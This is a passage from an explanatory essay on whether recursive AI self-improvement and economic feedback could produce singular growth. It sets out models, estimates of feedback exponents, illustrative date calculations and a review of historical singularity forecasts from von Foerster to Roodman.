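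More researchers or computers can't shorten the minimum time a round of improvement takes. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology to measure how much further improvement each improvement leads to in the next round. If that number is 1.5 and a round takes six months, a small gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however large the research effort.

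### What stops the rounds from shrinking

Ord estimates that generation times range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), to months for improving the way a model is trained, to decades for inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

The obvious objection to Ord's argument is that if some feedback is practically instantaneous, a delay elsewhere may not matter. Li and colleagues say that their proof does not cover a system with an additional instantaneous channel. Ord replies that the fastest loops change only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. A model could rewrite its own scaffold every few seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. Because its gains are bounded, such a loop would fail the second condition of the theorem.

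Slower loops can speed up too. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, considered AI systems that shorten the training of their successors. But a training run requires a certain number of operations, and experiments and chip factory construction take time. Ord expects each of these steps to reach a minimum duration. That is an engineering judgement, not part of the theorem, but it is hard to deny. A vertical asymptote would require the whole cycle of building and testing a better AI to shrink to minutes, then to microseconds, and then to keep shrinking for ever.

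Once the generation time stops falling, growth depends on what each round adds. If every round adds a fixed amount, A rises in a straight line. If every round adds a fixed percentage, growth is exponential. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is still super-exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote.

Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and sketches how an explosion might unfold in it. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as A approaches a ceiling.

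### What caps the height

Many processes that start exponentially later flatten into an S-curve. The standard equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K). At 1% of the ceiling, this rate is 1% lower than it would be without a ceiling. It falls to half at half the ceiling and to zero at the ceiling. Super-exponential growth could flatten in a similar way.

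The ceiling could be lower than the greatest intelligence possible in principle. Ord lists several possible limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks, and the available training data. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

Physics also limits computation. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A data centre drawing one gigawatt could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. This limit is very high, but better software could not get around it unless it computed without erasing information.

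Construction could slow AI down long before that. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence requires a hundred times as much computing power as broadly human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. If twice the necessary computing power is available when AI reaches human level, the supply takes nearly 16 more years to meet the higher requirement. Software progress alone would have taken less than 12 years. Burtsev chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates.

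People could also remove the asymptote on purpose. Jafari and colleagues propose caps on power use that would keep f(A) low enough to make the time to infinity infinite. Li and colleagues calculate that if developers moved a constant share of AI researchers to other work, such as safety, they would only postpone the asymptote. With the paper's illustrative values and no delay, growth would become exponential instead of singular if that share rose to 47% when AI was ten times as capable as now and to 85% when it was a thousand times as capable.

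### Asymptotes that come from the measure

An asymptote can also result from the choice of measure, without anything infinite happening. If a system stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizon that the AI testing organisation METR uses to rate AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it might still be worse than people at learning or original work.

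Whether progress looks super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. An asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

### Growth without an asymptote can still be enormous

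Ord doesn't find his result reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the "probably".

Growth in Burtsev's scenarios has a ceiling, so none of them reaches a vertical asymptote. Without feedback, his model takes 24 years to reach human-level AI and another 72 to reach superintelligence. Weak feedback, in which every gain fades from one round to the next, still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, human-level AI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. The dates depend on his assumptions, but the model shows that change can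 be very abrupt even with a ceiling and a half-year delay.

Like Davidson, Ord thinks a model with a singularity can be informative before it fails. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but still describe a very wide range of capabilities.

How well a continuous curve describes the economy depends on how long a round of feedback takes. The curve is a good approximation while output takes many rounds to double, but a poor one once output doubles within a single round. The hyperbolic economy described earlier starts at 2.5% growth and has its asymptote in year 40. If a round takes one year, the curve becomes unreliable around year 38, when output is already 20 times its original level and growth is 50% a year. The asymptote never arrives, but growth has passed Nordhaus's threshold of 20% three years earlier. If a round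 takes ten years, perhaps because it includes building new factories and power stations, the curve becomes unreliable around year 20, when output has only doubled and growth is 5% a year.

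## Why does the argument not supply a date?

Calculating a date from the equation dA/dt = kA^r requires the feedback exponent r and the initial growth rate, and nobody knows either number well enough. The equation also leaves out when machines will be able to do the work that starts the feedback loop, and how long the rest of the economy will take to respond.

### The time to the asymptote

The growth rate of A is g = kA^(r-1). When A rises by 1%, g rises by about (r-1)%. Since A rises at the rate g, the growth rate itself rises at the rate (r-1)g, so dg/dt = (r-1)g². The result is simpler for the reciprocal, 1/g:

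d(1/g)/dt = -(r-1)

In other words, 1/g falls by r-1 every year. At 3% growth, 1/g is about 33. If r is 2, it falls by one each year and reaches zero after 33 years, when growth is infinite. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t counts the years since then, the general formulas are

t* = 1/(g₀(r-1))

g(t) = g₀/(1 - t/t*)

1/g stays constant if r is 1 and rises if r is below 1, so there is no asymptote in either case. The table covers the case where the loop closed today, with the world economy growing at 3% a year.

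| Feedback exponent | Growth reaches 6% | Growth reaches 20% | Asymptote | Output when growth reaches 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17 years | 28 years | 33 years | 2 times today's |
| 1.5 | 33 years | 57 years | 67 years | 4 times |
| 1.1 | 167 years | 283 years | 333 years | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or less | never | never | never | – |

The growth rate always doubles once half the time to the asymptote has passed. With an exponent of 1.1, output would have to rise about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubled, so the economy might reach a physical limit before anyone noticed much acceleration.

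Halving the initial growth rate doubles the predicted wait for the singularity, whatever the exponent r. An error in r changes the wait most when r is close to 1. Mistaking 1.05 for 1.15 shortens the wait from 667 years to 222, whereas mistaking 1.95 for 2.05 shortens it only from 35 years to 32.

AI software starts from a much higher growth rate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the continuously compounded growth rate of software efficiency in language models at about 1.1 a year, which means that efficiency triples annually.

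| Feedback exponent | Asymptote | Software 1,000 times as efficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.05 | 18 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 | never | 6.3 years |
| 0.95 | never | 7.5 years |

With an exponent of 1.05, the asymptote is 18 years away, and with an exponent of 0.95 there is no asymptote. Yet the time the software takes to become a thousand times as efficient differs by only about two years between the two cases. That time depends mostly on how fast progress is at the start, while the asymptote date depends on the shape of the curve at levels of efficiency that software may never reach.

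### How well does anyone know the exponent?

Most empirical studies estimate λ/β, the ratio of the returns to research labour to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. This ratio is enough to tell whether r is above 1, but the date depends on the size of r, which is 1 + λ - β, and so on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1, the highest value Ord allows, then r is 2 minus one over the ratio.

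*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds to a list of earlier estimates a new one concerning inference efficiency, the amount of useful work a trained AI system does per unit of computing power. The table converts four of the estimates into waits, assuming that λ is 1 and that software efficiency initially triples each year. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

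| Estimate | Ratio λ/β | Exponent r | Time to asymptote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 1.47 | 1.9 years (1.3 to 14) |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 1.21 | 4.4 years (1.7 to never) |
| Inference efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 1.07 | 14 years (1.5 to never) |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues, 2024) | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 0.80 | never (8.5 years at the earliest) |

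Even a perfect measurement of the ratio of λ to β would not supply a date, because the wait also depends on λ itself. If the ratio stays the same, halving λ doubles the wait. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, has a default λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, which makes the ratio 1.25 and the exponent 1.08. With efficiency tripling each year, the asymptote would be 11 years away. With a λ of 1 and the same ratio, it would be four and a half years away.

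The ratio is past growth in efficiency divided by past growth in research effort. If λ is 1 and progress continues at its past rate when AI takes over the research, the time to the asymptote is one divided by the difference between those two growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, a difference of 0.06, which gives about 17 years. With efficiency growth a tenth higher, the time would fall to under seven years, and with it a tenth lower, there would be no asymptote. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02.

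Better data would help, but researchers have little. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that frequent measurements of software research are rare. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", a technique inspired by work on computer vision. If the neglected research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true ratio is higher than their estimate. Chan and colleagues point to an error in the opposite direction. Computing power grew quickly while software improved, and some software improvements work well only on a large scale, so past data may credit software with gains that depended on more computers.

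Computing power raises a more basic problem, because researchers need it for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at leading laboratories goes on computing. In a standard production function with that share, holding computing power constant cuts the effective ratio to a third of its value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI labour and computing power are complements. If they are, a shortage of computing power could stop the loop even while AI labour kept growing. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates range from no substitution between the two to easy substitution. For language models, the choice between these assumptions alone can change the answer from two years to never.

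### Nordhaus's seventy years

Growth in Nordhaus's model stays finite at every date, so the formula for t* does not apply, but the timing of its growth is also uncertain. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between workers and information capital, and capital productivity that rises by 10% a year. In this simulation, growth exceeds 200% a year after about 70 years.

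*Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post about the paper, points out that, oddly, growth accelerates in this result even though the rate of innovation never changes. Someone living in that economy could measure innovation accurately every year and still not know whether the take-off was ten years away or sixty.

Nordhaus says that slower growth of capital would greatly lengthen the wait. If machines improve by 10% a year, they become about 790 times as productive in 70 years. That improvement would take 137 years at 5% and 337 years at 2%. The take-off would be delayed by somewhat less, because the economy would have more time to build machines. Nordhaus notes that the exact timing depends on the parameters, but the shape of the curve stays the same as long as substitution is easy and machines improve quickly.

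The elasticity matters even more, because a value below 1 would rule out the take-off. Past estimates are close to 1, and Overcoming Bias interprets the best of them as below 1. Even if 1.25 were correct, the simulation starts in a "year 0" that isn't tied to any calendar year.

### When the loop closes and how fast it starts

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are approaching it. They report that the best systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. The length of these tasks at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Going from eight-hour tasks to three-month ones (some 500 working hours) takes six doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace and three and a half years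 at the older one.

Even that would not settle when the loop closes. If research consists of tasks that delay one another, the date depends on when AI learns to do the last important task, and a test made up of well-defined problems might not include that task.

The initial speed is uncertain because progress might jump when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer will have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress would immediately become a thousand times as fast if λ were 1, but only about 16 times as fast at GATE's value of 0.4. The four and a half years for an exponent of 1.2 would then shrink to less than two days if λ were 1, or about three and a half months if it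 were 0.4.

The two-day figure is not credible, because experiments would still take time and the generation time could not shrink that far. Ho and Whitfill also warn that economists built the underlying equation for inputs growing by a few per cent a year, but nobody has a tested equation to replace it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the initial speed-up and the returns to research as separate unknowns, along with how far software is from its limits and how quickly the returns to parallel labour diminish.

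### How long would the economy take to respond?

Better AI software does not raise output until firms use it. An early reader of Nordhaus's paper objected that businesses needed years or decades to learn to apply steam and electricity, and electrifying Britain and the United States took seventy years.

Computing is a harder case to interpret. While computation kept getting rapidly cheaper, American TFP growth peaked in the 1950s, slowed sharply after 1970, and averaged 1% a year between 2000 and 2014, by Nordhaus's figures. This could mean that firms take a very long time to reorganise around a new technology, or that cheap computation was never going to accelerate the economy because other inputs held it back. Until growth speeds up, the evidence fits both explanations.

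AI can spread much faster where the work is already digital. Anthropic, an AI company, reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% sixteen months later, in May 2026. Other companies may take longer, because Anthropic makes the technology, knows its own work well and has strong reasons to move quickly. Chan and colleagues caution that success on benchmarks may not raise productivity in real work. They also list sources of delay that even superhuman AI might not remove, including scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation. AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and administer it.

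AI researchers doubt that the economy would respond quickly to advanced AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that asked how likely explosive growth would be within two years of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. The median answer was 20%.

A good reply to the historical evidence is that people had to carry out electrification themselves, whereas capable AI systems could plan the reorganisation of a factory, train its staff and perhaps operate the robots that rebuild it. But this assumes that large numbers of machines capable of physical work already exist, and somebody has to build them first. The delay probably also varies by industry, from months for software firms to decades for construction or power generation.

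### An illustrative calculation

The following calculation illustrates how the uncertainties in the four unknowns add up. Its values are assumptions chosen for that purpose, not a forecast. It assumes every premise of the argument is true. AI takes over AI research, and progress accelerates until software is a thousand times as efficient as it was at that point. After a further delay, world economic growth passes 20%. The thousandfold threshold is arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out any initial jump in speed.

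The date is 2048 if every unknown takes its middle value. The last two columns show how the date changes if one unknown takes its early or late value while the other three stay in the middle.

| Unknown | Early | Middle | Late | Date if early | Date if late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year the loop closes | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2041 | 2058 |
| Feedback exponent | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 2047 | 2050 |
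| Initial growth rate of software efficiency | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2047 | 2050 |
| Delay in the wider economy | 2 years | 10 years | 25 years | 2040 | 2063 |

If all four take their early values, the date is 2031, and if all four take their late values, it is 2078. The range is 47 years wide even though nobody in this example doubts the argument. The range also has no natural upper limit, since the loop might close after 2045 and the economy might take longer than 25 years to respond.

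Most of the spread in dates comes from the year the loop closes and the delay in the economy, neither of which appears in the growth equation. The exponent determines whether there is an asymptote, but it moves the date by only three years, so settling the dispute over singular growth would hardly change the date. In the latest case, lowering the exponent from 1.05 to 0.95 would remove the asymptote and postpone the date from 2078 to 2081.

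### Can such a wide range still be useful?

Someone who expects a singularity could reasonably reply that a forecast doesn't need a single date. Davidson and Houlden give probabilities for the size of a software explosion but no year for it. According to Forethought's summary of their paper, such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A government can plan around figures like these without knowing when the explosion will start.

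A range of dates can yield probabilities in the same way. The three values for each of the four unknowns make 81 combinations. If each combination is equally likely, there is about a 10% chance that the world economy will be growing by 20% a year before the end of 2036 (8 combinations) and a 44% chance that it will be before 2050 (36 combinations). Even a one-in-ten chance of such growth within about a decade would be extremely important. Chan and colleagues argue that preparations for an intelligence explosion should begin before the evidence is complete, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish.

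The 10% figure is less reliable than its arithmetic suggests, because it depends on the equal weights. Someone who assigns a two-thirds probability to the loop closing in 2028 gets 20%. Anyone who thinks the premises have only a 50% chance of being true has to halve either figure. Disagreements about the next ten years are therefore mainly about when AI will be able to do the work and how quickly firms will use it.

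The most useful thing to measure also depends on what we want to predict. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. In the illustrative calculation, knowing the initial growth rate of efficiency would narrow the range of dates by about three years, and knowing how long the economy takes to respond would narrow it by 23 years.

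## What happened to singularity dates fitted to history?

A forecaster can date a singularity by extending a historical trend instead of estimating when machines could do the work. If population or output has followed a curve with a vertical asymptote for centuries, the asymptote gives the date. The best-known date of this kind is Friday 13 November 2026, which three researchers published in *Science* in 1960.

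### The doomsday formula

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) contrasted people with other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers rise more slowly as the bottle fills and then level off. But people can communicate and form coalitions. They suggested that a large enough coalition is like a single player in a game against nature, and that it plays better as it grows. Population would then grow by a higher percentage the larger it was.

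They assumed that the percentage growth rate is proportional to some power of the population. To find the power, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the calendar year. The formula's typical error was about 7%. Because the power is almost 1, population doubles each time the number of years left halves. The feedback exponent r is about 2.01, practically the same as in Kremer's simple model, which attributes the feedback to ideas.

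The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that it was von Foerster's birthday. But the three claimed that the year was robust. They calculated that, using population figures from their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

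The table compares the formula with actual population in the middle of each year. (The last figure extends the World Bank's count of 8.06 billion for 2023 by two years of growth. The percentages come from unrounded figures.)

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error of the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 11% too low |
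| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 14% too high |
| 2025 | 131 billion | about 8.2 billion | 16 times too high |

For three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-ups in *Science*, including his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

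The growth rate had fallen behind the formula much earlier. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.6% in the mid-1960s and 2.4% in the mid-1980s. By Kremer's figures, actual growth fell from 2% in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s. The growth rate had therefore already stopped rising when Umpleby found population ahead of schedule.

The population trend ended with the demographic transition. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) cites United Nations (UN) figures showing that births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had been confident that technology would feed everyone for at least three more generations, and a lack of food did not end the trend.

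Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated when population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They did not expect that to happen, and they wanted people to prevent such growth. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the date and was using it to draw attention to the problem. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

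### A straight line towards zero

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tested the formula on data up to 2023 by plotting 1/N against time, where N is the population. Hyperbolic growth appears on this plot as a straight line that reaches zero at the asymptote date. For example, suppose there are 1 billion people 200 years before the asymptote, 2 billion 100 years before it and 4 billion 50 years before it. With N in billions, 1/N falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first 100 years and from 1/2 to 1/4 in the next 50, which is a constant rate. Exponential growth appears as a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero.

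Between 1800 and 2000, the actual figures lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. Yakovenko therefore confirms the 1960 result for recent centuries, but not for the whole of the last 2,000 years. He finds that population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, then followed a slowly accelerating curve with its asymptote in 3130. Around 1700 it switched to the much steeper path towards 2030, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Someone fitting his earlier curve in 1700 would have missed the later asymptote date by 1,100 years, whereas von Foerster and colleagues thought Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years. The two results use different data and equations, and the gap between them is a fair measure of how much such choices matter.

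After 2000, the points rise above the line. Yakovenko replaces the line with a curve that approaches zero and then turns back:

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²) / 263 billion

Long before 2030, the 32-year width makes little difference and the curve is nearly straight. In 2030 only the width is left in the formula, so population peaks at 8.23 billion. The width comes from the fit, and he explains its size by arguing that population can't keep growing faster once the time it takes to grow becomes comparable to a human lifetime. This resembles Ord's argument about generation times.

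Yakovenko's predicted peak is already in doubt. If population has grown by about 0.9% a year since the 2023 count, it passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) gives 132 million births for 2025, which implies about 60 million deaths if population is growing by some 70 million a year. For growth to stop in 2030, births would have to fall by more than half within five years, or deaths more than double. The same paper reports the UN's projection of a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. In 2019, the UN still expected 10.9 billion people in 2100. Its forecasts have moved towards Yakovenko's, but the two peak dates are still more than fifty years apart. He replies that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history, which is true but doesn't help much in predicting a date.

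The curve also gets growth rates wrong. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968. The curve puts growth at about 1.4% that year and has it peak at just under 1.7% in the late 1990s. It therefore dates the start of the slowdown about thirty years late, even though it follows the size of the population closely for three hundred years.

The bend in the data also doesn't determine what comes next. The physicist Sergei Kapitza removed the asymptote too, but with a formula in which population levels off instead of peaking. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's formula because it puts the fastest growth at the date where the straight line reaches zero, and population growth was already slowing by then. Yakovenko's own formula fits better, but he chose it because physicists use it to keep curves from crossing zero, not because of anything known about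 families. His formula is symmetrical around its peak, so it has population falling to 5.8 billion by 2062, the level it gives for 1998, but nothing observed so far supports that decline.

### Adding economic output

Slower population growth does not necessarily rule out an economic singularity, because output per person can also grow. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) found faster-than-exponential growth in world population up to 1970, in world output up to 2000, and in long-running stock market indices.

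Fits to historical data do not determine the singularity date well. According to Yakovenko, Johansen and Sornette tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found a reasonable fit to population for each. The later the date, the higher the inverse power of the time left that fitted population. The exponent was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050.

A close fit is also weak evidence for a particular curve, because almost any steeply rising curve fits data that rise this steeply well. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) compares two curves for the years 1 to 1973. In a simple hyperbola, the quantity doubles when the time left before the singularity halves, and in a quadratic one it quadruples. The simple hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in population. It also accounts for 99.6% of the variation in output, but the paper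 concludes that the quadratic curve describes output better.

World output has also stopped growing hyperbolically. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) plots one divided by world output and finds that it falls in a straight line, then bends towards slower growth.

The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) says that the economy has doubled every 15 years for about a century and might switch "within the next 50 years or so" to a doubling time between a month and four years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, close to Nordhaus's threshold.

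Hanson turned this into a model in 2000. As Roodman describes it, output over two million years is the sum of several exponential terms that have been growing all along. If a sector of 1,000 units doubles every thousand years and a sector of one unit doubles every hundred, the small sector overtakes the large one after about 1,100 years. The whole economy then seems to shift from slow growth to fast, although neither sector's growth rate has changed. Hanson used the pattern of past shifts to project the next, after which the economy would double in days. A model like this has no asymptote unless ever faster shifts follow one another without end.

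Hanson's dates also vary. In June 1998, the same month as the message, he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), an essay based on the supply of and demand for investment. In it, he expected the fast mode in "roughly another century and a half", or around 2150. A pattern based on two or three earlier shifts gives little information about when the next one will come.

### Roodman's random histories

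David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that allowed for accidents. A plague reduces output, and a smaller economy then grows more slowly, so one bad century can delay everything that follows. Ordinary curve fitting treats each such deviation as an isolated error. Roodman instead used the mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices, in which every random shock affects all later growth. Informally, his equation is

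growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, s sets the overall speed, B equals the feedback exponent r minus 1, and δ is a small constant loss, for instance from forgotten skills. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. That makes r about 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output goes to infinity before 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In half of the histories that start in 10,000 BCE, output goes to infinity by 1527. In those that start from actual output in 2019, the median year for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

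In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, and Roodman's tests give reasons for doubt. He fitted the model to the data before a given year and calculated the percentile at which the next observation fell in the model's predictions. If the equation were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, while the four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Growth in the nineteenth century was therefore faster than earlier history suggested, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. Runs of errors in the same direction indicate that the equation is missing something.

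Roodman's curve gives a date as early as 2047 in large part because it implies faster recent growth than the economy has had. On the curve, annual growth is roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left, or about 6.4% in 2019, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. With an exponent r of 1.55 and a starting growth rate g₀ of 3.7%, the formula t* = 1/(g₀(r−1)) gives 49 years, or 2068. A starting rate of 3% gives 2080.

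The choice of data also moves the median date, as these variants from Roodman show.

| Data used | Median year of explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (his preference) | 2047 |
| The same, with early output lowered by up to 63% | 2050 |
| The same, with early output raised by up to 170% | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
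| Output since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same, with another economist's estimates of early output | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The median date of 2022 has already passed. Nineteen more years of data moved the preferred version's date from 2031 to 2047, so it receded almost as fast as time passed. Roodman posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but the text is from June 2020 and the data end in 2019, so 2047 is not a recent estimate. His curve puts output in 2025 at about $120 trillion in 1990 dollars. If the economy has grown by 3% a year since 2019, actual output in 2025 was only about $88 trillion.

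Roodman takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could accelerate, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. In one simulation, he let production use up natural resources. Output accelerated much as before, then fell to zero when the resources ran out.

He also argues that the steady growth of the last two centuries may be a pause in a longer acceleration, because economists can explain acceleration more simply than constant growth. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth, a common explanation for steady growth, fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. He could be right about the pause, but we can't use his explanation to predict the date of a singularity if it allows for pauses of unknown length.

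### Are the ancient data good enough?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel objects that the data for early history are too poor to distinguish a hyperbola from a few periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last. Only a hyperbola would give a date for a singularity, since after a jump to faster growth, the growth rate could stay constant for centuries or jump again within a decade.

The historical figures are certainly poor. Roodman uses error ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700. Historians have also copied and adjusted one another's estimates, so agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Kremer and Roodman both use, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

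Early output is even less certain than population, and Roodman infers it from population for most of the period his series covers. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplies 4 million people by an assumed subsistence income of $400. For later dates without an income estimate, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore has income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

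Errors in population estimates can produce much larger relative errors in growth rates. If the estimates at the two ends of a thousand-year period are each wrong by 50%, in opposite directions, the estimated growth rate is off by about 0.11 percentage points a year. That is more than twice the growth rate on Yakovenko's curve in the year 1, which was 0.05% a year. Errors of that size could hide a step or create a false one.

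Roodman's dates barely change when he alters the early figures, as the 2043 and 2050 in the table show, but he raised or lowered all of those figures together, which leaves most of the curve's shape intact. He also found that the data clearly reject constant exponential growth over the whole period, but Garfinkel's alternative is several exponentials, not one.

Coefficient Giving replies, more convincingly, that growth has clearly become much faster over history, whatever the exact curve, so even someone who distrusts every detailed model should give some probability to another acceleration. This argument is hard to dispute and doesn't depend on the quality of the estimate for 5000 BCE. But it doesn't predict a date, since the acceleration could come in any century.

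Better ancient data might not end the disagreement, because people interpret even the modern record differently. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, and that this amount occasionally changes. Between changes, the percentage growth rate slowly declines.

### The mechanism and the date in each case

Extrapolating a date assumes that every link in the feedback loop will hold until then. The link from output to population had broken by the 1970s. If AI systems replace the missing people, as Roodman thinks they might, growth could accelerate again, but curves fitted to the past contain no information about when.

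| Fit | Mechanism | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Growth rose with population until families became smaller. | 2026, wrong because the condition failed |
| Yakovenko | The hyperbola began around 1700 and ended around 2000. | A population peak in 2030, which depends on the formula he chose |
| Johansen and Sornette | Output accelerated as well as population. | 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fit population reasonably well |
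| Hanson | Growth jumps from one constant rate to another. | About 50 or about 150 years after 1998 |
| Roodman | Output can feed on itself if it increases every input, including ideas. | 2047, or between 2022 and 2060 with other data on output |

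## What dates do forecasters give now, and on what grounds?

Most forecasters today estimate when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work, rather than extrapolating a curve from thousands of years of history. Their dates range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because the dates refer to different events.

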